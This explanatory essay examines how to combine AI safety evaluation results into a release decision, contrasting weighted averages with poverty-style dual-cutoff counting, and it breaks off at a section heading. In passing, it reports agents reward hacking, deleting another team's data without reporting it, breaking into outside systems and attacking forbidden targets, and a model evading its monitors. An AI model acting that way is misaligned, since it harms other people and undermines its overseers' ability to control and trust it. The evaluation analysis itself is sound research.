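# Counting failures against minimums or averaging scores when deciding whether an AI model is safe enough

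## From many test results to one release decision

Before an AI company releases a new model, its staff and outside testers evaluate the model's safety. They check whether it could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network, how well its protections hold up against a determined user, and what it does when it works on its own. The tests produce many results, sometimes dozens, which rarely all support the same conclusion. Someone has to use them to make a single decision about whether to release the model.

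To turn many test results into one release decision, a company can average them, giving more weight to the hazards it considers worse, and release the model if the average is high enough. Or it can set a minimum for each hazard, count how many minimums the model misses, and hold the model back if the count reaches a set number. Economists count this way to decide which households are poor. The two rules can lead to opposite decisions about the same model, even with the same test results.

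### What a safety evaluation produces

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, divides evaluations into two groups. Some assess only the model's output: testers ask it questions, for instance about virology protocols, and grade the answers. Others assess what people can do with the model. These include red-teaming, in which testers try to break the model's protections, and uplift studies, in which researchers compare how well people do a task with and without the model. Both groups measure proxies for the harm people worry about, such as whether the model shortens the planning of a biological attack in a hypothetical scenario, because nobody carries out a real attack to test a model.

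One common test result is the rate at which attacks get past a model's safeguards. A jailbreak is a prompt written to extract help that the developer trained the model to refuse. Gray Swan, a security company, publishes results from its own tests in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, including the chance that a jailbreak works within one attempt. For chemical weapons, that chance is 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, the figures are 2.9% and 6.2%.

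Rates are true quantities, so 4% is twice 2%, but they depend on the number of attempts. If attempts were independent (in real attacks they are not), a 1.4% chance of success per attempt would grow to about 19% over fifteen attempts, and a 5.7% chance to about 59%, widening the gap from about four percentage points to forty. Some published rates already cover many attempts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with that model, reports an attack success rate of 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Those are the chances of at least one success in fifteen attempts at prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a web page or file so that the model obeys them instead of its user. Averaging the 8.5% with Gray Swan's 5.7% would combine a fifteen-attempt rate with a single-attempt rate.

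A second kind of rate measures how often agents cheat. Agents are models that use tools to work through a task without a person directing each step. NIST, the US standards agency, calls it "reward hacking" when a model in training settles on an unintended solution that earns a high reward. The behavior can persist after release. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent whose job was to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. By Gray Swan's figures, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, averaged over 25 scenarios.

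In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, an independent evaluation group, reported that models exploited bugs in its scoring code even though the same models, when asked, disavowed such strategies and showed that they knew users did not want them. This suggests that the cheating rate measures a tendency rather than incompetence, so a more capable model will not necessarily cheat less.

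The remaining kind of result is a level instead of a rate. Several developers have policies that set *capability thresholds*, levels of dangerous ability that require stronger safeguards. OpenAI calls its thresholds High and Critical. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. The first is to find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems and build working exploits for them without human help. The second is to plan and carry out new kinds of attack from start to finish against well-defended targets, given only a general goal. OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at Critical in cybersecurity, at High in biology and chemistry, and below High in AI self-improvement.

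These levels are ordered, but no one can tell from their definitions whether the step from High to Critical is as large as the step up to High. Suppose an analyst writes 0 for below High, 1 for High and 2 for Critical. GPT-6 Astra, with one category at each level, then averages 1, the same as a model that is High in all three. If the analyst instead writes 5 for Critical, which preserves the order just as well, Astra's average rises to 2 while the other model's stays at 1. The comparison therefore depends on the analyst's choice of numbers, and no evidence can settle which numbers are right.

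Assigning a level also takes more judgement than its one-word label suggests. OpenAI at first reported only that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, and reached the firmer conclusion after further testing. OpenAI called Astra's High rating in biology and chemistry precautionary. It was based partly on four tests of laboratory troubleshooting, and Astra scored above OpenAI's indicative threshold on three of them.

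### Ability, tendency and safeguards

A capability level describes what a model can do, a cheating rate describes what it tends to do, and a jailbreak rate describes how well its safeguards hold. *Path to Astra* reports all three for a single model. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests the ability to turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI designed a test of the model's tendencies after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026. The testers gave models extremely hard hacking problems and planted easier, forbidden targets in the surrounding infrastructure. GPT-5.6 Sol went after the forbidden targets in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. Astra's safeguards also held more often, refusing 91.5% of the requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for Sol. Astra was therefore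 more dangerous than Sol in ability but safer in the other two respects, and anyone who wants one number for "cyber risk" has to decide how to weigh these results against each other.

Even two tests of the same tendency can rank two models differently. For AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), staff at the UK government's AI Security Institute switched off the classifiers that normally block harmful cyber activity, so that they could see what the model would attempt. In their simulations, Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than Sol. OpenAI's planted-target test, also run without cyber safeguards, had put the two models in the reverse order. The scenarios differed, so the results don't contradict each other, and OpenAI warned that its test covered only two planted services and was limited evidence about other tasks. Each score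 describes how a model behaved in a particular test, which is narrower than the hazard named in the score's label.

Occasionally a single figure mixes ability with safeguards. One of the biology tests in the OpenAI system card has sixty multiple-choice questions on know-how that scientists rarely write down, with an indicative mark of 80%. Astra scored 63.33%, but it had refused many of the questions. When OpenAI counted every refusal as correct, the score rose to 90%. The refusals are a good sign for Astra's safeguards but provide almost no evidence about its ability.

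Test results usually include some averaging before anyone considers release. OpenAI tested its models on office tasks containing traps such as ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions. Sol produced some harmful outcome 18.8% of the time overall, but the rate was 38.0% for unauthorised transactions and 0.4% for circumventing restrictions. When OpenAI gave Sol a written policy on when to stop and ask the user, the rate for unauthorised transactions fell to 7.4%. Which of these figures to use depends on what the reader needs it for.

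### Ranking, rating and release

People combine safety results for at least three purposes, and a method that suits one may be wrong for another.

Ranking models doesn't require deciding how safe is safe enough, because the best of a bad group still comes top. The order also changes with the hazard. The seven best models on Gray Swan's cheating test all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, while Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the strongest on prompt injection. A single league table has to combine the two results somehow, but ranking a model wrongly does no direct harm.

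Buyers can use a rating as advice, but they make their own decision about deployment. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) describes Gray Swan's tracker as partly a way for businesses to judge the risk of deploying a given model. Buyers differ in what they can tolerate. In *Measuring What Matters*, Goh, Khoo and colleagues (2025) contrast a maker of aerospace parts, which may care little about hateful content and a great deal about wrong technical answers, with a companion chatbot, where the priorities are reversed. Their safety score is the share of test prompts that get a safe response, and they decline to name a general pass mark for it. They suggest using the first results as a baseline, and point to AILuminate, a benchmark that grades systems relative to a reference model. They also warn that a perfect score does not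 mean zero risk, and that a poor score need not rule out deployment, because a buyer can add protections such as a login.

A release decision, the subject here, is different because one company makes it for everybody, including people who will never use the model and cannot add a login to it. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the process. That text dates from April 2025, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that a new version was on the way. The decision may come in stages, since OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats a company's internal use of a model separately from release to the public. It may also come with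 conditions, which make the decision less absolute but still require a yes or no. For example, OpenAI at first gave Astra's most advanced cyber abilities only to a small group of testers.

The evidence behind that decision was mixed. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the day Astra was released, has seven main findings. Astra resisted jailbreaks better than Sol and respected security restrictions more often. But it was also harder to monitor. It had more control over what its written reasoning revealed, and it could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI weighed these findings and released the model. The overview contains no formula for the weighing, so an outsider cannot tell how bad the monitoring result would have had to be to outweigh the good ones.

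### One model under two rules

An invented case shows where the two rules lead to different decisions, and it uses the following terms. A *dimension* is one hazard or safety property on which a model gets its own result. The model's *score* is that result, written so that higher is safer, so a jailbreak rate of 1.4% becomes a score of 98.6. Each dimension has a *minimum*, and a score below it is a *failure*. The *count cutoff* is the number of failures at which the model is not safe enough to release. *Dual-cutoff counting* is named for its two cutoffs, which are the minimum in each dimension and then the count cutoff.

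Take two models and five dimensions. Every score is the percentage of attempts or runs that ended safely, so the units at least match.

| Dimension | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Help with chemical weapons | 98 | 84 |
| Help with cyberattacks | 97 | 84 |
| Prompt injection | 96 | 84 |
| Cheating on tasks | 95 | 84 |
| Help with biological weapons | 40 | 84 |
| Average, equal weights | 85.2 | 84 |
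| Failures, with every minimum at 70 | 1 | 0 |

Model A is excellent on four hazards and very poor on the fifth, where three in five jailbreaks succeed. If the company releases any model that averages 80 or more, it will release Model A, which even ranks above Model B. This is called *compensation*, because good results on some hazards make up for a bad result on another. With equal weights, a point gained on the cheating score cancels a point lost on the biological weapons score.

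With the count cutoff set at one, a single failure blocks release. This *any-failure rule* blocks Model A and allows the release of Model B. It no longer matters whether Model A scores 95 or 100 on cheating, because points above the minimum on one test can't make up for a failure on another.

Averaging can be stricter than counting. With a count cutoff of two, Model A has only one failure, so the counting company releases it. Suppose its score on biological weapons then falls from 40 to 5. The average drops to 78.2 and the averaging company holds the model back, but the counting company still releases it because it still has only one failure. A count cutoff above one allows some failures however deep they are, so it reintroduces compensation in a cruder form.

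Anyone choosing a release rule has to decide whether a model's strength on one hazard should ever make up for weakness on another, and if so, how much. A rule that allows this benefits developers of models with uneven results, as well as customers whose work has nothing to do with the weak spot. The people exposed to the weak spot carry the risk, and few of them have any say. They are harmed by a *false release*, which lets out a model that is not safe enough, while developers and customers are harmed by a *false block*, which holds back a model that is safe enough.

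## What a weighted average computes and when it is the right rule

A company that averages multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results:

S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, or S = Σ wⱼxⱼ for short.

Here xⱼ is the model's score on dimension j and wⱼ is that dimension's weight. The weights add up to one, and the company releases the model if S reaches a pass mark.

### The exchange rate between hazards

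If the score on dimension i drops by one point, the weighted average S drops by wᵢ. Each point gained on another dimension j raises S by wⱼ, so a gain of wᵢ/wⱼ points on j restores S. If biological weapons have a weight of 0.4 and cheating has a weight of 0.1, a four-point gain on cheating offsets a one-point loss on biological weapons. The ratio doesn't depend on the scores, so the required gain is four points whether the biological weapons score falls from 95 to 94 or from 6 to 5.

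Giving a hazard more weight makes a low score on it harder to offset with high scores on other hazards, but not impossible. Model A in the previous section scored 40 on biological weapons and averaged 96.5 on the other four hazards. With a pass mark of 80, the averaging company would block Model A if biological weapons had a weight above about 0.29 and the other hazards shared the rest equally. But at a weight of 0.3, a model with perfect scores on the other hazards would still pass with 34 on biological weapons. At the equal weight of 0.2, it would pass with zero.

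If every other score is 100 and the pass mark is T, the lowest passing score on a dimension with weight w is 100 − (100 − T)/w. So an average with a pass mark sets a minimum for each dimension, but usually one so low that nobody would choose it on purpose. To get the minimum of 70 that the counting company used, the averaging company would have to give biological weapons two thirds of the total weight, which would leave the other four hazards with almost no influence.

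Real models have uneven scores of this kind. *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (2025) gives the share of safe responses in ten domains. The six best models all averaged above 83%, yet none responded safely to a majority of the prompts on privacy and impersonation. *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026) reports a starker case. In its tests of longer conversations, GLM-4-9B had an overall mean of 0.61 but a mean of −0.85 on its weakest risk mechanisms.

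### Scales and easy tests

The effect of a weight depends on the scale of the score it multiplies. Analysts often rescale each set of scores so that the worst model tested gets 0 and the best gets 100. If scores for cheating run only from 90 to 100, rescaling makes each original point count ten times as much. With equal weights, a hazard on which the models barely differ then has as much influence as one on which they differ widely.

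Stretching also makes a model's result depend on which other models are in the pool. Suppose Model P scores 96 on cheating and 80 on jailbreaks, while Model Q scores 92 and 90. Cheating scores in the pool run from 90 to 100 and jailbreak scores from 0 to 100. After stretching, P averages 70 and Q averages 55. If someone then adds a model that scores 50 on cheating, P averages 86 and Q averages 87, so Q now ranks above P although neither model has changed. A company with a pass mark of 75 would have held both models back before the addition and would release both after it.

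*Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (2026) uses this kind of scaling in a composite score for twelve models, which it offers only as a description. Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 100, which means it did best among the twelve, not that it is safe. Two of the composite's four measures are also nearly the same, with a correlation of 0.996, so the composite counts one result twice. An analyst who weights overlapping tests equally gives one hazard double weight, perhaps without noticing.

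Easy tests distort an average in a different way, by raising every model's score while barely separating the models. Li, Han and colleagues (2025) ran mainstream models through 57 safety datasets for *Libra-Leaderboard* and found that the average score was above 0.9 on about a third of the tasks. Suppose the averaging company adds five tests on which every model scores 99. Model A rises from 85.2 to 92.1 and Model B from 84 to 91.5, which halves the gap between them. The version of Model A that scored 5 on biological weapons, which the company held back at 78.2, now averages 88.6 and passes. The company could raise its pass mark to compensate, but only if it noticed that the easy tests had inflated the scores.

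### The case for adding harms

So far the weights have been someone's opinion about importance, but they can instead be based on expected harm. Let xⱼ now be the rate at which a model causes incidents of type j, so lower is safer. Let wⱼ be exposure (the number of occasions when such an incident could happen) times the harm per incident. Then Σ wⱼxⱼ is the expected harm from releasing the model. Dividing each weight by the sum of the weights makes them add up to one again without changing any comparison between models.

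Suppose an agent does a million tasks a year and cheats on 1% of them, at a cost of $50 each time, or $500,000 in total. It also faces 100,000 prompt injections, of which 2% succeed, at an average loss of $1,000, or $2 million in total. If the developer halves the injection success rate and lets the cheating rate rise to 3%, the combined loss stays at $2.5 million. Customers as a group are no worse off, so the company should want a rule that lets the improvement make up for the decline. The losses can be added this way even if the incidents tend to happen together, because the expected value of a sum is always the sum of the expected values.

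Adding up harms also exposes a weakness in the any-failure rule. For example, a model might pose ten equally serious risks, each measured as a fraction of its own limit.

| | Ten risks | Total | Any-failure rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 0.9 on all ten | 9.0 | release |
| Model D | 1.1 on one, 0.1 on nine | 2.0 | block |

Model C is just inside every limit and Model D is slightly over one, so the any-failure rule releases C and blocks D, even though C's expected harm is four and a half times D's. This would make sense only if crossing the limit added extra harm of more than seven times the limit. Many limits are round numbers that someone picked from a smooth range, and crossing them causes no sudden increase in harm.

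The conclusion also doesn't depend on exact weights. Model D is still better unless its one bad risk is more than 36 times as harmful as each of the others, so a company with only rough estimates of harm could be confident in a comparison like this one.

### How little is known about the weights

Most safety tests don't supply even rough estimates. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on yes-or-no rates, such as the share of attacks that succeeded. Only 36 distinguished degrees of severity, and 14 of those gave principled reasons for their grades. Yu and colleagues express expected harm as the benchmark's rate times prevalence times severity, and point out that benchmarks report only the rate.

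Prevalence alone can change which hazard looks worst. In the real chatbot conversations that Yu and colleagues used, sexual content made up 5.93% of queries and self-harm 0.05%, so the same rate of bad answers would produce nearly 120 times as many incidents involving sexual content. However, one incident involving self-harm may be far worse than one involving sexual content.

To show what the full calculation involves, Yu and colleagues estimated the yearly copyright liability of a chatbot with 1,000 daily users. They multiplied about three million queries a year by the 1% that attempt a jailbreak, the 1% of attempts that succeed, a one in a thousand chance that an infringement leads to a lawsuit, and a typical award of about $32,000. This gave around $10,000 a year. But awards in their data ranged from a few hundred dollars to nearly $3 million, so the same formula can give anything from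 about $100 to about $1 million. Copyright is also a relatively easy case because courts publish their awards, while nobody has a comparable record of harm from AI-assisted biological attacks.

Experts can supply the weights when records are inadequate. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Performance on International Maritime Dangerous Goods Code Compliance*, Thomas, Shum and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 1,678 questions about carrying dangerous goods by sea. Two experts rated each topic from 1 to 10 for how dangerous mistakes would be, and the team used these ratings as weights within each of the test's four sections. The composite score was the unweighted average of the four section scores.

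Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model, scored up to 95.8% on the multiple-choice section, against an estimated 83.8% for human trainees. Across all the models, the easiest topics, such as classification and documentation, averaged 82% to 85%. Stowage (where on the ship a cargo may go) and segregation on board (which cargoes the crew must keep apart), which the experts had rated the most dangerous to get wrong, averaged about 50%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, at its highest reasoning setting, scored 75.5% on the whole section, just above the trainees' pass mark of 75%. It scored 82.3% on the questions relevant to people who pack cargo, but only 70.8% on those for people who load ships.

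Thomas and colleagues concluded that a composite score isn't a sufficient criterion for deployment, because a model that scores 80% overall may be unreliable where mistakes do the most damage. This is a judgement rather than a measured effect, since they didn't study any model in use and they tested recall without access to the rulebook. But the limited range of the weights is a good reason to accept it. On a scale from 1 to 10, no topic can count more than ten times as much as another. If a segregation error that starts a fire at sea is a thousand times worse than a paperwork error, the weights can't reflect that difference.

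### Catastrophes and attackers

A factor of 36 was enough to reverse the verdict on Models C and D, but it looks far too small for comparing help with biological weapons to cheating on office tasks. Nobody knows the right factor. If a successful attack could kill anywhere from a thousand to ten million people, that term outweighs the rest of the sum, and the total becomes a guess about one number. The company might as well judge that hazard separately and say so. Letting a good score offset a bad one also loses its justification here, because a lower cheating rate does not make up for people's deaths.

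Harm may also grow faster than the incident rate. Yu and colleagues note that doubling the rate of harmful answers on extremism may more than double the damage, because its effects spread through society. A weighted average can account for this if the company uses a curve to convert each rate into harm before adding, but the company then has to know the shape of the curve as well as the weight.

An average can also hide rare, severe results within one dimension. In *SHARP*, Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026) scored eleven models on 901 socially sensitive prompts and compared each model's mean harm with its mean harm on the worst 5% of prompts. They report that models with similar average risk can differ more than twofold in their worst cases. Their main results support this claim less than one might expect, because the two measures rank the models in the same order except for one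 neighbouring pair. The plain mean would therefore have been almost as good for ranking these models, but not for setting a pass mark, because harm on the worst prompts was roughly four to eleven times the mean.

Exposure, the other half of each weight, can't be treated as fixed when people are trying to cause harm. Suppose ten attackers are using Model C or Model D. If one attacker tries each risk, total harm is 9.0 for C and 2.0 for D, as before. If all ten exploit the model's weakest point, C still totals 9.0 but D rises to 11.0, so the any-failure rule picked the right model. D becomes the more harmful model once more than about 78% of the attackers can switch to its weakest point.

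Risk analysts faced this problem long before AI evaluations. Several methods for protecting American infrastructure against terrorism calculated risk by multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequence. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, warned that such methods can fail to direct resources to where they reduce risk most. Threat depends partly on vulnerability, because attackers look for whatever the defender has left unprotected.

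How far attackers can switch depends on what they want. A thief can replace one kind of fraud with another, but someone set on releasing a nerve agent may have no interest in phishing, and when an agent cheats on its task, no attacker is making the choice. Switching is easiest between different ways of attacking the same hazard. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) states that average vulnerability over any mix of attacks can't exceed vulnerability to an attacker who picks the most effective one for each input. The gap can be large. In *INSEP* (2026), which compares defences for open models, composite scores fell by 7% to 58% when the worst attack replaced the average over attacks.

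Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, found the same thing across 18 models. They put each harmful request to a model in several rewordings and in a simulated workplace scenario. When they kept only the lowest score for each request, overall safety scores fell by 14 to 37 points. Part of any such drop comes from noise, because the lowest of several noisy scores is below their average. But an attacker who can retry also benefits from that noise.

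A company that wants to add up harms should therefore use the worst result across attacks within each hazard, and add only across hazards. Even then, a plain sum suits only incidents that are common enough to measure and easy enough to fix, where nobody is looking for weaknesses to exploit. An agent's everyday mistakes in office work nearly meet these conditions, but help with building weapons meets none of them.

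### Means that punish a weak score

Some leaderboards keep a single number but use a different kind of mean, so that one bad score costs more. Most of these belong to a family called power means:

M = (Σ wⱼxⱼʳ)^(1/r)

The number r controls how much a weak score matters. With r = 1, M is the ordinary weighted average, or arithmetic mean. As r approaches 0, M becomes the geometric mean, which is the product of the scores, each raised to the power of its weight. With r = −1, it is the harmonic mean, which averages the reciprocals of the scores and takes the reciprocal of the result. As r falls without limit, M approaches the lowest score. With equal weights, the models from the previous section have the following values of M.

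| | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (40 on biological weapons) | 85.2 | 80.9 | 75.2 | 40 |
| Model A with 5 on biological weapons | 78.2 | 53.4 | 20.7 | 5 |
| Model B (84 on everything) | 84 | 84 | 84 | 84 |

The geometric mean ranks Model A below Model B, but A would still pass with a mark of 80. Under the harmonic mean, A fails. At the far end of this family of means is the minimum, where high scores cannot compensate for a low one. Releasing a model only if its lowest score reaches 70 is the same as applying the any-failure rule with a minimum of 70 in every dimension.

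For small changes, the exchange rate in a power mean is (wᵢ/wⱼ) × (xⱼ/xᵢ)^(1−r). When r is 1, the rate is constant at wᵢ/wⱼ. For any lower r, offsetting a lost point on i takes more points on j as xᵢ falls. With equal weights and a cheating score of 95, offsetting a lost biological weapons point in the geometric mean takes about 2.4 cheating points when the biological weapons score is 40, and 19 when it is 5. In the harmonic mean, it takes about 5.6 and 361.

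HiveTrace uses both harmonic and geometric means in its leaderboard of filters that separate harmful requests from safe ones. Within each dataset, it takes the harmonic mean of the share of harmful requests caught and the share of safe requests let through. A filter that blocks everything catches all the harmful requests but lets through none of the safe ones, so it gets 0 instead of the 50 that an arithmetic mean would give. HiveTrace then takes the harmonic mean across related datasets and the geometric mean across groups of datasets. Scores of 95, 95 and 30 have a harmonic mean of 55, so HiveTrace exaggerates when it says that the weakest dataset defines the group's score. HiveTrace publishes no confidence intervals and cautions that small differences in rank may mean nothing.

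Zeros cause problems for these means. A single zero makes a geometric mean zero, however small that dimension's weight, and HiveTrace's formula requires every group score to be above zero. If an analyst has rescaled the scores so that the worst model in the pool gets 0, that model's composite is 0 even if it was only slightly worse than the next-worst model.

Li and colleagues use a milder penalty for weak scores when they combine safety with capability. Both are measured from 0 to 1, and the overall score falls with a model's distance from the point where both equal 1. A model with 0.5 on safety and 0.9 on capability gets 0.64, while one with 0.7 on both gets 0.70, although the two have the same arithmetic mean. High capability can still make up for low safety. A model with 0.5 on safety and 1.0 on capability gets 0.65, ahead of a safer model with 0.6 on safety and 0.65 on capability, which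 gets 0.62. Emmerson and colleagues combine the two in a weighted geometric mean, which also penalizes weak scores, but they count capability against a model because a capable model can do more damage.

### The Human Development Index

The United Nations Development Programme faced the same choice of mean with its Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, education and income for each country. The index previously used an arithmetic mean. Herrero, Martínez and Villar (2010) proposed a geometric mean in a research paper for the programme, and that year's Human Development Report adopted one. Rodríguez, the programme's head of research on the report, defended the change in *What the new HDI tells us about Africa*. He argued that a country that has just been through an HIV epidemic should put more emphasis on health than it did before, and that an arithmetic mean does not allow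 for this.

Martin Ravallion, a World Bank economist, calculated how much extra income would offset the loss of one year of life expectancy under the new formula, a geometric mean (*Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, 2011). In Zimbabwe it was 51 cents per person per year, and in the richest countries about $9,000. The highest valuation was over 17,000 times the lowest, while the ratio between the corresponding incomes was 460. The change to this formula had lowered the implied value of a year of life in all but eight of 169 countries.

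The low figure follows from the formula. Because the index uses the logarithm of income, the value of a year of life is Y × ln(Y/Y₀) ÷ (L − L₀), where Y is income per person, L is life expectancy, and Y₀ and L₀ are the bottoms of the two scales. Zimbabwe's income was barely above Y₀, so the logarithm was close to zero. A geometric mean rises most when the weakest dimension improves, and in Zimbabwe that was income. The index therefore gave a very low monetary value to everything else there, including years of life.

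Rodríguez replied that the index measures people's capabilities, not their welfare, and that a huge ratio was to be expected because extra income adds almost nothing to capabilities in a rich country. Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, found this inconsistent, because Rodríguez called the trade-offs irrelevant while faulting the old index for its trade-offs. Ravallion was right on that point, because any formula that turns several scores into one number sets exchange rates between them, whether or not its designers think about them.

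In *The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution*, Zambrano (2017) found that the kind of index Ravallion preferred had more sensible trade-offs than the official one but ranked countries less sensibly. Zambrano traced each problem to particular assumptions and showed how to build an index without them.

An AI company that switched to a geometric mean to protect against weak scores could get a similarly odd result. In one version, Model A scores 5 on biological weapons and 95 on cheating. If its developer raised the first score to 6, the second could fall to about 79 without lowering the geometric mean. Customers would have an agent that cheats about four times as often, and the model would still provide very little protection against people seeking biological weapons.

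## How dual-cutoff counting works in poverty measurement

The Human Development Index combines national figures, so it can't show whether the people who die young also had little schooling. A poverty measure has to start with individuals and classify each one as poor or not poor. Alkire and Foster (2009) proposed dual-cutoff counting as a way to do this in *Counting and Multidimensional Poverty Measurement*.

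Dual-cutoff counting uses the economist Amartya Sen's division of poverty measurement into two steps. Identification determines who is poor, and aggregation combines the results for the poor into one figure for the population. Most of the method's useful properties, and most of the arguments about it, depend on doing identification first.

### From achievements to a count

The data form a matrix with a row for each person i and a column for each dimension j. The entry yᵢⱼ is the person's *achievement* in dimension j, which corresponds to a model's score, and zⱼ is the minimum for that dimension. Here is an invented population of four people.

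| | Income ($ a day) | Schooling (years) | Food (kcal a day) | Water (litres a day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum zⱼ | 10 | 6 | 2,000 | 50 |
| Ana | 12 | 8 | 2,400 | 20 |
| Ben | 5 | 3 | 2,100 | 60 |
| Carla | 8 | 3 | 1,500 | 50 |
| Dan | 30 | 12 | 2,500 | 100 |

The analyst replaces each achievement with 1 if it is below the minimum and 0 if it isn't. Each 1 is a failure, which economists call a *deprivation*. Adding up a person's row gives their deprivation count, cᵢ.

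| | Income | Schooling | Food | Water | Count cᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Ben | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Carla | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Dan | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A person is poor if cᵢ is at least k, the count cutoff. With k = 2, Ben and Carla are poor. The analyst then changes every entry in the rows of the non-poor to 0, which economists call censoring. Ana's 1 for water becomes 0, so nothing about her affects the rest of the calculation.

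Counting a person's deprivations requires data on every indicator for that same person. *Multidimensional Poverty Measurement and Analysis* (2015), by Alkire, Foster and colleagues, includes this requirement in the first step of its textbook version of the method. An analyst with one survey of incomes and a separate survey of water supplies can work out how common each deprivation is but can't count how many any one person has.

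### Earlier counts and the two extreme rules

Researchers counted deprivations long before 2009. In *Poor Britain* (1985), Mack and Lansley classed people as poor if they had three or more of 26 deprivations. In a 2003 UNICEF report on child poverty, Gordon and colleagues classed children as living in extreme poverty if they were deprived in two or more dimensions. Atkinson discussed this kind of counting the same year, and called the any-failure rule (k = 1) "union" and the all-failures rule (k = d, the number of dimensions) "intersection".

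The theoretical work on poverty measures had developed largely apart from these counts and nearly always assumed the any-failure rule. Alkire and Foster accept that this rule makes sense if a person truly needs enough of everything to avoid poverty. With many dimensions, though, it often labels most of a population poor, including people whom few would describe that way. The all-failures rule has the opposite fault, since someone who is healthy but lacks everything else does not count as poor.

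Both faults get worse as dimensions are added. With ten independent dimensions, each with a 10% deprivation rate, the any-failure rule would label 65% of people poor, and the all-failures rule one person in ten billion. A count cutoff of three would label 7% poor. Real deprivations tend to occur together, which narrows the gap between the two extremes but still leaves it wide.

Alkire and Foster's contribution was to treat the two rules as the ends of one family, with a value of k for every rule in between, and to build measures of total poverty that work for any k. A later section covers how to choose k and the minimums.

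### Measuring how much poverty there is

The simplest total is the headcount ratio, H, the share of people who are poor. In the example it is 2/4, or 0.5. A second figure, A, is the average share of dimensions in which poor people are deprived. Ben is deprived in 2/4 and Carla in 3/4, so A is 0.625. The *adjusted headcount ratio* multiplies the two:

M0 = H × A = 0.5 × 0.625 = 0.3125

This is also the number of deprivations among the poor, five, divided by the sixteen that the whole population could have.

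M0 doesn't measure how far anyone is below a minimum. For that, Alkire and Foster use the gap (zⱼ − yᵢⱼ)/zⱼ, the shortfall as a share of the minimum. Ben's income is half the minimum, so his gap is 0.5. M1 is the sum of poor people's gaps divided by the same sixteen, which equals H × A × G, where G is the average gap across their deprivations. M2 is calculated the same way, but with each gap squared. If Carla's income fell from $8 to $7, or Ben's from $5 to $4, M1 would rise by the same amount, but M2 would rise about twice as much for Ben because he is already further below the minimum. All three measures extend a family of income poverty measures that Foster, Greer and Thorbecke published in 1984.

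The next table shows what happens to the measures after various changes, each made separately to the original data.

| Change | H | A | M0 | M1 | M2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.313 | 0.122 | 0.053 |
| Carla's water rises to 500 litres | 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.313 | 0.122 | 0.053 |
| Ana's water falls to 5 litres | 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.313 | 0.122 | 0.053 |
| Carla's food falls to 1,000 kcal | 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.313 | 0.138 | 0.065 |
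| Ben's water falls to 40 litres | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.134 | 0.056 |
| Ana's income falls to $9 | 0.75 | 0.583 | 0.438 | 0.166 | 0.076 |

Carla already had enough water, so getting ten times as much doesn't change the poverty measure. Alkire and Foster call this property *deprivation focus*. It means that a surplus in one dimension can't make up for a shortfall in another, whether or not the person is poor.

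Ana's loss of most of her water changes nothing either, because she isn't poor and the analyst has censored her row. Alkire and Foster also want this property, which they call *poverty focus*, because a measure of poverty shouldn't respond to the circumstances of people who aren't poor. The result looks harsh here, since Ana has only five litres a day, a tenth of what she needs, but with k = 2 no single deprivation, however deep, can make her poor.

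When Ben loses access to enough water, H stays at 0.5 because he was already poor, but M0 rises because he now has three deprivations instead of two. Alkire and Foster prefer M0 to H mainly because of this difference. A government that reports only H gets no credit for relieving one of Carla's three deprivations, because she would still be poor. M0 would fall by 1/16. If Ben still had only two deprivations, relieving one of them would lower M0 by 2/16, because he would stop being poor and his remaining deprivation would no longer be counted. So a government can still lower M0 more by helping people who only just count as poor.

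The same jump happens in reverse when Ana's income falls to $9. She gains one deprivation, but M0 rises by two sixteenths because her lack of water now counts as well.

### Ordered categories, groups and dimensions

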